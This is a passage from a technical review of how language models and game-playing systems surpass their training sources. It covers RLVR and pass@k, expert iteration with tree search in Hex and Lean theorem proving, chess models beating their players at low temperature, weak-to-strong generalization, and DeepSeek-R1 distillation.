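| Qwen3-8B | Distillation from a stronger model | 116 | 66.4% |

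The small RLVR gains may partly be due to chance. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing every attempt in one set of 1,024 and a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next set. The base model might therefore have solved some of the newly solved problems if it had been given another set of attempts. The 1.5B models gained only six to eleven problems, which is too few to rule this out.

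Distillation produced far larger gains, which supports the view that the small models could learn solutions that they could not find themselves. The comparison is loose because the distilled models had different base models and training. Skywork-OR1 did best among the RLVR models, and it was trained with a higher temperature and other measures to keep its attempts varied. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that this extra exploration helped.

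### Pretraining and the edge of competence

Outsiders don't know exactly what data Qwen and Llama were pretrained on, so it is hard to tell a new ability from one the base model already had but rarely showed. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models. Each had 100 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic stories. The number of operations in a story set its difficulty, and a response counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

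Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges and measured pass@128. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range it used. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved within 128 attempts, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not reliably raise pass@128 on these longer problems.

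These results explain much of the disagreement. Mathematics benchmarks resemble material that large models have already seen, so RLVR adds little there beyond reliability. It can add more on unfamiliar puzzles. The gains at 15 to 20 operations are also clear evidence against a fixed coverage limit, because practice on problems the model could already solve enabled it to solve others without any demonstration of how to do so.

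Pretraining still had to supply the basic skills. In another experiment, the stories came in two settings, such as a zoo and a school, and any pretraining problems set in the second were of the simplest kind. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues also found that some supervised training on worked solutions before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems, with the same amount of computation. The models were tiny and the tasks artificial, so the thresholds may not apply to large models.

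The study's practical advice is to choose problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and to choose new ones as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that ordering the training problems can move the limit at large k. This can work only if easier problems exist that teach the missing steps.

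## Expert iteration with search in board games and formal proof

In rejection sampling and RLVR, the model writes a whole response before a program checks it. A search procedure can instead compare alternatives at every step and find solutions that the model would almost never write in one pass. In expert iteration, developers train the model on what the search finds, then search again with the improved model. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method under that name and tested it on the board game Hex.

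### Learning Hex from a tree search

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons. One player tries to join the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain, and the other tries to join the left and right edges. Only one can succeed. The experiments used a nine-by-nine board.

The learner is a neural network that looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability, without looking ahead. Its teacher is a Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many imaginary games from the current position, keeps a record of how each move fared, and spends more of its time on the moves that are doing well. Once the loop is running, each round has four steps:

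1. The network plays games against itself, and the program saves positions from them.
2. From each saved position, the search plays out 10,000 imaginary games with the network's guidance and records how often it tried each move.
3. The researchers train the network to give each move a probability equal to its share of those tries.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next round.

At each turn of an imaginary game, the search picks the move a in position s that has the highest value of

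r(s,a) / n(s,a) + c · √( log n(s) / n(s,a) ) + w · π(a | s) / ( n(s,a) + 1 )

Here n(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, n(s,a) is the number of times it has tried the move there, r(s,a) is the total reward from those tries, and π(a | s) is the network's probability for the move. The formula adds the move's average reward so far, a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried, weighted by c, and a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability, weighted by w. The network's bonus shrinks as the search tries the move more often, so the network guides the search at first and the results of the games determine its final choice. With w = 100, the value in the paper, a move with a network probability of 0.3 has a bonus of 0.3 after 99 tries and 0.01 after 2,999.

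Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and that these moves win 40%, 70% and 30% of the time. A player who samples moves from the network wins 45% of games. A search that plays out each move often enough finds that the second is best and wins 70%. If the search spent 10%, 85% and 5% of its tries on the three moves, a network that copies those shares wins 65% without any search. The next search then starts from the better move and can spend most of its 10,000 games on the positions that follow it.

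The network and the search together are therefore a stronger teacher than the network alone. A model that judges its own work can use only the information it already contains, whereas the rules of the game determine who won each simulated game, regardless of the network's prediction.

Anthony and colleagues first trained a network to imitate an unguided search. The network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so without searching it matched the play of a search that used 10,000 simulated games. When the network then guided the search, the guided version won 97% of its games against the unguided one. Guidance halved the search's speed but was worth the lost speed, since an unguided search with twice as many simulated games won only 56% against the original.

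Training the network to match the share of tries that the search gave each move also worked better than training it to copy only the move the search finally chose. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning 57% of games against the other. The shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on the choices that matter.

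Within a round, the network can at best match the teacher it copies, but the teacher improves between rounds. Later networks, playing without search, comfortably beat the earlier combinations of network and search that had supplied their early demonstrations. Expert iteration also learned faster and reached stronger play than a policy gradient method that started from the same network and used no search.

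The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both simulated 10,000 games per move, and 59.3% when MoHex simulated ten times as many. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. A newer version of MoHex was about 250 Elo points stronger than 1.0 on a larger board, so these matches don't show that the final program was the best in the world. The program had trained without human games and was still improving when training stopped.

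### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind independently developed the same loop for the board game Go. Its earlier program, AlphaGo, had learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions and had gone on to beat leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with only the rules and outperformed AlphaGo. AlphaZero then extended the approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and beat leading programs in both. The reinforcement learning and games textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as learning and reasoning beyond the human level, at least within board games.

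Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as their Hex program. AlphaGo Zero also estimated who would win using a second output of its network, instead of random play to the end of the game. A new version became the teacher only after it beat the current one in a match.

AlphaGo Zero added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search might try any legal move. Otherwise, the search might never try a good move to which the network gave a very low probability, and the mistake would persist. For the same reason, the Hex program tries every legal move from the starting position of a search at least once. Coverage is much less of a limit in board games than in language, because a program can list all the legal moves in a Go position but not all the possible next steps of an argument.

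The exact rules of a board game let the search work out the consequences of a move without error. They also determine the winner, so the network can't be rewarded for exploiting a judge's mistakes. Self-play provides an opponent of matching strength at every stage of training. A beginner that played only champions would lose every game and learn almost nothing about which of its moves were better.

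### Search in formal mathematics

Lean, a proof-checking language, gives mathematical proof exact rules and a definite outcome. A user states a theorem and then enters commands called tactics, for example to rewrite an expression using a known result. After each tactic, Lean returns either an error or a list of the remaining goals. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, point out two ways in which formal proof is harder than a board game. The number of possible moves is infinite, because a tactic can include a formula that the model has to invent. There is also no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level. A model given a theorem far beyond its ability fails, and nothing in the set-up produces an easier theorem to practice on.

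Search helps most with long proofs. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model proposes the right tactic 20% of the time at each step. Without search, it would write the whole proof correctly about once in 10 million attempts. If a program could recognise the right tactic immediately, the model would need about five proposals per step, or 50 in total. Lean checks only whether a tactic is valid, and many valid tactics don't help finish the proof. Real searches therefore fall between these extremes, depending on how well they identify the most promising unfinished proof.

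### A curriculum of statements

Polu and colleagues used a language model with 774 million parameters and first trained it on the human-written proofs in mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. To look for a proof, their search picks the most promising open goal and samples eight tactics from the model, repeating this up to 512 times. The model also estimates how promising a goal is by predicting how short its proof would be.

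In each round, the researchers run the search on every statement in a collection. They add the steps of the proofs that Lean accepts to those from earlier rounds, then retrain the starting model on all these steps and the human proofs. Goals that the search reached but never proved serve as negative examples for the estimates of proof length.

After eight rounds of expert iteration on about 25,000 statements from mathlib, the share of held-out theorems the model could prove in one search rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. With 64 searches per theorem, it rose from 72.0% to 75.8%, so the training did not narrow what the model could prove within that many attempts. By the end, more than 90% of the training data was model-written. The model also found shorter proofs of the training statements, averaging 4.0 tactics instead of 4.8.

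People had already proved all of those statements, so the researchers also tested the loop on 5,600 inequalities supplied without proofs. A program generated these by combining well-known inequalities to a depth of zero to six. The model received proofs for only 100 separate examples, all at depth one. The loop proved six of the 800 inequalities at depth six, while repeated searches without retraining the model proved none. The result is small, but it supports the finding by Zhang, Neubig and Yue that practice on problems within a model's reach can help it solve problems that were previously too hard.

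The researchers then translated 327 exercises, mostly from textbooks for mathematics competitions, into Lean without writing proofs. With these and the inequalities added to the loop, the score on miniF2F, a test of 244 competition problems, rose from 33.6% to 36.6% with 64 searches per problem, or about seven more problems solved. About half of that gain had already come from training on mathlib statements alone. The models could rarely chain more than two or three difficult reasoning steps.

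### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced a much larger system, AlphaProof, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) later published its method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. AlphaProof is an agent in the style of AlphaZero that learns by searching for proofs in Lean. According to DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the paper, a system based on Google's Gemini models supplied it with statements by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. There are more statements than problems because the translator wrote many versions of each problem.

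When a problem is especially hard, AlphaProof generates many variants of it and trains on those while still working on the original, according to Particle News. Some variants are presumably easier than the original, so training on them can provide intermediate difficulty, as playing an equally strong opponent does in a game.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems, the equivalent of a silver medal. Nature Asia (2025) reported that the researchers still saw limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

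### Most of the gain comes early

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, used expert iteration to move an existing prover into a new field. They started from BFS-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that specialises in competition problems, and trained it for undergraduate optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function. The loop searched for proofs of statements from mathlib, two textbooks and nearly 7,000 other problems. The researchers tested the result on 400 optimisation theorems:

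| Version | One search per theorem | 32 searches per theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.25% | 32.00% |
| After two rounds of expert iteration | 28.75% | 50.00% |
| After further training on preferences between tactics | 37.75% | 55.25% |

Most of the improvement from expert iteration came in the first round, and each later round added less. Li and colleagues think the model proves the easy and moderate theorems in the first round. The theorems that remain need longer proofs, which give the model more chances to make a mistake.

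Returns also diminished in the experiments by Polu and colleagues, where the success rate on held-out mathlib theorems rose roughly with the logarithm of the model's number in the sequence. The ninth model scored 6.3 percentage points higher than the first. If that trend continued, gaining another 6.3 points would take 72 more rounds, up to the 81st model.

Expert iteration still did better than training on proofs from books. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model directly on Lean versions of the textbook proofs, it proved fewer theorems than before. The books' style was unfamiliar to the model, and it learned to propose valid tactics that did not advance the search. The proofs it had found itself were closer to its usual style. Fine-tuning on model-written solutions has the same advantage in ordinary mathematics.

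Their final stage of training targets valid steps that lead nowhere. For example, a theorem might say that for positive numbers u and v,

Σ ( u log(u/v) − u + v ) ≥ 0

A tempting tactic for proving that Σ ( u log(u/v) − u + v ) is non-negative splits off Σ v, which is obviously positive, and leaves Σ ( u log(u/v) − u ) to prove non-negative. With a single pair, u = 1 and v = 2, the original sum is about 0.31, but the remaining sum is about −1.69. The new goal is false, so the search can use up its whole budget without finding a proof. Li and colleagues therefore paired the tactics on successful paths with alternatives that had failed, and trained the model to prefer the successful ones. This raised the success rate by nine points with one search per theorem, but by only about five with 32 searches.

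### Statements, computing time and translation

As in RLVR, the model learns most from problems that it solves only some of the time. Polu and colleagues' model proved only 100 of the 327 translated exercises, which suggested to them that the collection had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. Statements take much less work to write than full proofs, but a person or a program still has to supply them in the right order of difficulty.

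Search also takes a lot of computing time. Training the 774-million-parameter model on the full collection took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on one A100, a processor then common in AI training. Each round included roughly 33,000 searches of about six minutes each, so searching accounted for more than half of the total. Larger models succeeded more often per attempt, but with the same amount of computation, making more attempts with a smaller model often worked better.

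Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. AlphaProof's translator succeeded on its first attempt only 60% of the time, according to DAIR.AI's summary. Such errors do limited harm during training, because a mistranslated statement can still be true, and a proof of it is then a correct demonstration. They matter much more when someone wants the answer to a particular question. Polu's group counted two IMO problems as solved, but one was a much weaker version of the original. In December 2026, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* reported that translations of research papers into Lean still needed human review.

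### Theorems that no person had proved

By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that no human had proved. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that this proof and some of the other results have certificates in Lean, and that almost nobody had understood any of the results when they appeared. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, wrote that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code".

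A month earlier, OpenAI had used the same model to settle a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that smooth motion can break down in a finite time. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026) of the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) describes how another Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Code, wrote over three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core encryption of the messaging app Signal.

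These systems have gone beyond what human demonstrators could show them, at least on these problems. It is much less clear how much expert iteration contributed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on the problems it attempted and estimates of the computation used, on average equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but it does not explain how OpenAI trained the model. Dent (2026) adds in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which also describes the model's use rather than its training.

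A proof verified in Lean is not evidence that the model that found it was trained using Lean. According to OpenAI's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, its agents found the Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it. Willison also quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his drafts and got no answer.

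OpenAI has disclosed a little more about an earlier model that reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 IMO problems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had developed it as a general-purpose reasoning model and that it wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools. Two of its developers told Scientific American that they had used reinforcement learning and let the model think for hours. Neither reinforcement learning nor long thinking time requires a tree search or a formal proof checker. The published evidence for expert iteration in mathematics therefore comes from systems such as AlphaProof and OptProver, rather than from OpenAI's results of late 2026.

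## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language models to continue the records of amateur chess games, copying good and bad moves alike. Some of the models played better than the strongest players in the records. The researchers use the term transcendence for when a model scores higher than the best of the people who produced its data. Their training is simpler than expert iteration because it doesn't use search to find better moves than the network would play alone, or the rules of the game to check which moves win.

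### Training under a rating cap

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website that gives every player a rating. Zhang and his co-authors trained 50-million-parameter models, which they named ChessFormers, on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. A ChessFormer reads a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learns to predict the next character. It is never given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

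To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine. A model that failed to write a legal move in five tries lost the game. The researchers repeated these games at sampling temperatures from 0.001, where the model almost always writes the most probable character, to 1.5, where it chooses more randomly than the players it learned from.

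At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its players. Models surpassed their caps only at low temperatures.

### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose k players contribute equally to the data, and player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y | x). With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training to predict the moves produces the players' average:

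f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

If each move has a fixed value, a model that imitates the players perfectly and samples at temperature 1 has an expected score equal to the average of theirs. Its expected score therefore can't be higher than the best player's.

Lowering the temperature τ changes the probability of each move from p(y) to

p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

As the temperature τ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most common choice, so the model in effect plays the move that would get the most votes from the players it learned from. Self-training by majority vote requires many sampled responses to count the votes, but here the model's probabilities already contain the count. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best player at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always playing the move with the most votes would also beat that player.

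Suppose 40% of players choose the best move in a position and the rest split evenly over three others. A model that imitates them perfectly picks the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, about 57% at 0.5, 99.7% at 0.1 and always at 0. In another position, 45% of players make the same mistake and 35% find the best move. The model then picks the best move 35% of the time at temperature 1 and never at 0. Lowering the temperature therefore removes mistakes that are scattered across different moves, but makes a mistake more frequent when it is the players' most common choice.

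The best move wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other single move, so very few players have to understand a position. The paper proves this for a group of specialists who each play perfectly in one kind of position and at random everywhere else. With ten specialists and 20 legal moves, the best move gets 14.5% of the votes, 10% from the one specialist who knows it and 4.5% from the nine who guess. Every other move gets 4.5%, so the best move always wins.

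ChessFormer only approximates a vote over moves, because it chooses one character at a time. If 35% of players open with e4, 25% with Nf3 and 20% with Nc3, the most common first character is N. The model then plays Nf3, although e4 is the most popular move.

To find where the extra strength came from, the researchers took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001, and used Stockfish to compare each move with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1 from the same position. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model's move matched Stockfish's top choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1. Its play was still far from the best, but it made fewer serious mistakes, which matters because a single blunder often decides the game at this level.

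This gain comes from removing noise, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge when they write that they found no evidence of "novel abstract reasoning". They also tested language models on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, and got better answers at lower temperatures. That result supports the noise-removal explanation but doesn't show transcendence, because the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

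### Why the third model failed

The researchers suspect that the games capped at 1500 were not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, they suggest, while a 1500 player does not resemble a noisy 2000 player. To test this, they sampled a million games from each dataset and found the positions that occurred more than 100 times. For each position they calculated the normalised entropy of the moves played,

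H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂(number of legal moves)

which is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players choose every legal move equally often. Average entropy was highest for the games capped at 1000 and lowest for those capped at 1500, as they had predicted.

This evidence is weak because it compares only three datasets and misses the middle of the game. The positions that recur that often come mostly from openings and endings, since nearly every position from about move 16 until the endgame is unique. Entropy also doesn't show whether the most common move is a good one.

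The limit may instead come from the model. The two successful ChessFormers reached about the same rating despite learning from quite different players, and the third did no better. A small network that plays without being given the board position might have trouble getting past a rating of 1500, whoever it learns from.

Evidence from other chess models fits this second explanation somewhat better. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of players near one rating between 1100 and 1900. They report that all nine play above the level they were trained on, but don't say by how much. They compare playing the weakest version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out. If mistakes also average out among players rated 1900, a lack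 of variety at 1500 can't be the full explanation.

Badanin (2026) trained *CHSM8*, a model with 210 million parameters, on over a billion games by players rated at least 1800. In 200-game matches, it beat every other public model in the comparison that had learned without rewards, preference tuning or search, including one with 13 times as many parameters. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised its strength only from 1837 to 1890 on Stockfish's scale, which suggests that the lack of better demonstrators was no longer its main limitation. Neither figure shows that CHSM8 surpassed its players, because Stockfish's scale isn't comparable with their Lichess ratings and the training data had a minimum rating but no maximum.

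Maia also gives a real example of a shared mistake. In one position, a pawn move to b6 is tempting but wrong, and the networks predict that players will keep choosing it until they reach a rating of around 1500. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as losing the queen for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. A vote is least likely to remove predictable blunders like these.

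### Denoising, selection and generalisation

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass its sources and places the chess result among them. Denoising cancels errors the sources make independently. Selection relies on different sources knowing about different subjects. Generalisation combines facts from several sources into an answer none of them had.

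To test the three separately, the researchers built a large web of facts about invented people, places and other things, so that a pretrained model couldn't already know them. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about these facts. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete sentences such as "The {relation} of {head} is".

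In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held plausible but false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

Selection can work without a low temperature, because people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about both fields, a model that imitates them at temperature 1 also scores 60%. If each field's specialist writes 90% of the text on it, the model scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%. For two experts a and b, the paper proves that transcendence at temperature 1 requires

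E[ (r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b) ] > 0

where r is an expert's expected score on a question and g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote. On average, whoever knows more about a question has to write more about it.

In the selection experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. Accuracy rose as the experts kept closer to it. With enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

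Generalisation was much harder. Each expert knew one subject area, and the test questions joined two facts from different areas. For example, one expert might know the country where a person was born, while only another knew that country's capital. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 80,000 examples of joined facts from within single areas. It learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of the questions that crossed areas. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most frequent answer of the right type, scored 20%. Rewording the individual facts in varied ways raised accuracy to 37%.

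When the model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, since some expert knew each of the two steps.

Unlike denoising and selection, generalisation gave answers that none of the sources could supply in these experiments, but its effect was modest. The taxonomy doesn't cover the discovery of skills that the sources lack entirely, which the paper leaves to future work.

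### Strong students with weak teachers

A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can also surpass its teacher. In this case much of the extra ability comes from the student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gave the standard test in 2023. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes their measure, performance gap recovered, as

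PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

where the terms are the accuracies of the student, its teacher and the large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 50%.

The students, from the GPT-4 family, nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers and more than 40% when the teacher was only slightly weaker than the student. When predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

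A student that fit unlimited data perfectly would copy all of its teacher's errors and recover none of the performance gap. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. The paper reduced this effect by adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. For the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

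The ceiling in this measure is the student's performance when trained on correct labels. Recovering the gap therefore shows that weak labels can draw out ability that the student mostly acquired in pretraining.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which of the teacher's errors get through. In the simplest case they analyse, the student can represent only certain patterns, and its error is

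student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

Here e is the teacher's error, Pe is the part of it that falls within those patterns, and A is the error the student would make with perfect labels. The student filters out the rest of e. In one of the paper's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A less accurate teacher can therefore train a better student if its mistakes are harder to learn. Comparing teachers on unlabelled data doesn't solve this, because their disagreements don't reveal an error that they all make. The analysis covers a simple kind of learner, not the fine-tuning of a whole language model.

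Later work has found other sources of gain and at least one cause of failure. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks. It attributes the gains partly to complementary knowledge. A student that scores 60% can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that scores 70%, if each can answer questions the other can't. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows that the method can fail when a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. Its remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about.

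### Reasoning learned from weaker teachers

The labels in those experiments were short answers. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, had small teachers write full reasoning traces for problems from MATH and fine-tuned larger students on them. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had trained with RLVR, so they reasoned explicitly at some length. The student in this table, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 60.2% on a MATH test before training:

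| Teacher's size | Teacher's score | Student trained on all traces | Student trained only on traces with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| 1.5B | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |

The student reached 80.2% when trained directly with RLVR, barely more than when trained on filtered traces from a teacher about a fifth of the student's size. Training on the weakest teacher's traces made the student worse unless traces with wrong answers were first removed using an answer key.

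The teacher's habit of reasoning explicitly mattered more than its size. Unfiltered traces from the 1.5B teacher raised the student to 71.2%, while traces from a 32B model without RLVR raised it only to 67.2%. Even traces that all ended in wrong answers raised it to 70.2%. The student could hardly have learned to solve the problems from wrong answers, so it probably learned how to lay out a long solution. After training on the 1.5B teacher's unfiltered traces, the student's responses on another competition test grew from about 880 tokens to about 1,550.

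Some of the improvement may come from the student simply learning to give a usable answer. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the untrained student scored 14.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give one. Training on the wrong-answer traces raised its score to 35.9%.

Yuan and colleagues argue that their method can take a student beyond what its base model knew. They report only pass@1, which can't distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one, and base models of this family can already solve most such problems given enough attempts. The student did surpass its teacher, but most likely because the traces taught it to use mathematics it had already learned. The method also depends indirectly on a checker, because the teachers had learned to reason by being rewarded for answers that matched an answer key.

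## DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its reasoning

Distillation usually trains a weaker student on a stronger teacher's outputs, the reverse of the weak-to-strong experiments. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose parameters anyone could download, along with six smaller models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from R1's training. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning alone to train a model the same size as one of these students, so outsiders can compare the two methods directly.

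### How DeepSeek made 800,000 demonstrations

R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for any one token. DeepSeek first trained this model with RLVR and no demonstrations. The result, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, up from 15.6%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and trained it in four stages, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes:

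1. The researchers sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept the readable ones with correct answers. People rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of them.
2. They trained the resulting model with RLVR, adding a reward for reasoning in a single language.
3. They sampled several responses per problem from this model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set.
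4. A second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, produced R1.

The six students learned from the dataset made in the third stage. The researchers used fixed rules to check the answers where they could. For other problems, they used DeepSeek-V3 (the ordinary chat model built on the same base) to compare the response with a reference answer. They also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Much of the dataset's non-reasoning portion came from DeepSeek-V3's own fine-tuning data.

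Mathematics and code make up 75% of the 804,745 demonstrations, and science questions only about 1%. A mathematics demonstration averages about 6,100 tokens and a general one about 1,400, and the whole set contains roughly 4.3 billion. According to DeepSeek, making the data took 5,000 hours of processor time and cost about $10,000, while training R1-Zero took 101,000 hours.

Four of the students started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two from Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek trained each on the dataset for two or three passes with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It left out reinforcement learning to show what distillation could do alone, though it expected that adding this step would improve the students substantially. The students still benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had used to train the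 model that generated their traces.

### How close the students came

The 32B student and the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning both started from Qwen2.5-32B. All scores are for a single attempt, averaged over several samples. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
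| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Checkpoint after the second stage | 74.0% | 95.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 32B model, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The student scores lower than R1 on every test, but its training traces came from an earlier version of R1, the model after the second stage, which appears to be the checkpoint in the table. On AIME, the student scores only 1.4 points below that checkpoint, with about a twentieth of its parameters.

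The third stage trained the full-size base model on the same dataset, and on some tests this model did outscore the checkpoint that had written the reasoning traces. It scored 78.1% on AIME, 4.1 points more than the checkpoint, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is little more than one problem. It also scored higher on LiveCodeBench, at 64.6%. The other two scores in the table differed from the checkpoint's by half a point, one higher and one lower.

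A 32B model trained with reinforcement learning alone did much worse than the 32B student, although its training lasted over 10,000 steps and used more than five million sampled responses. Even the 14B student beat it on all four tests. The 7B student beat it on the two mathematics tests but not on science or code.

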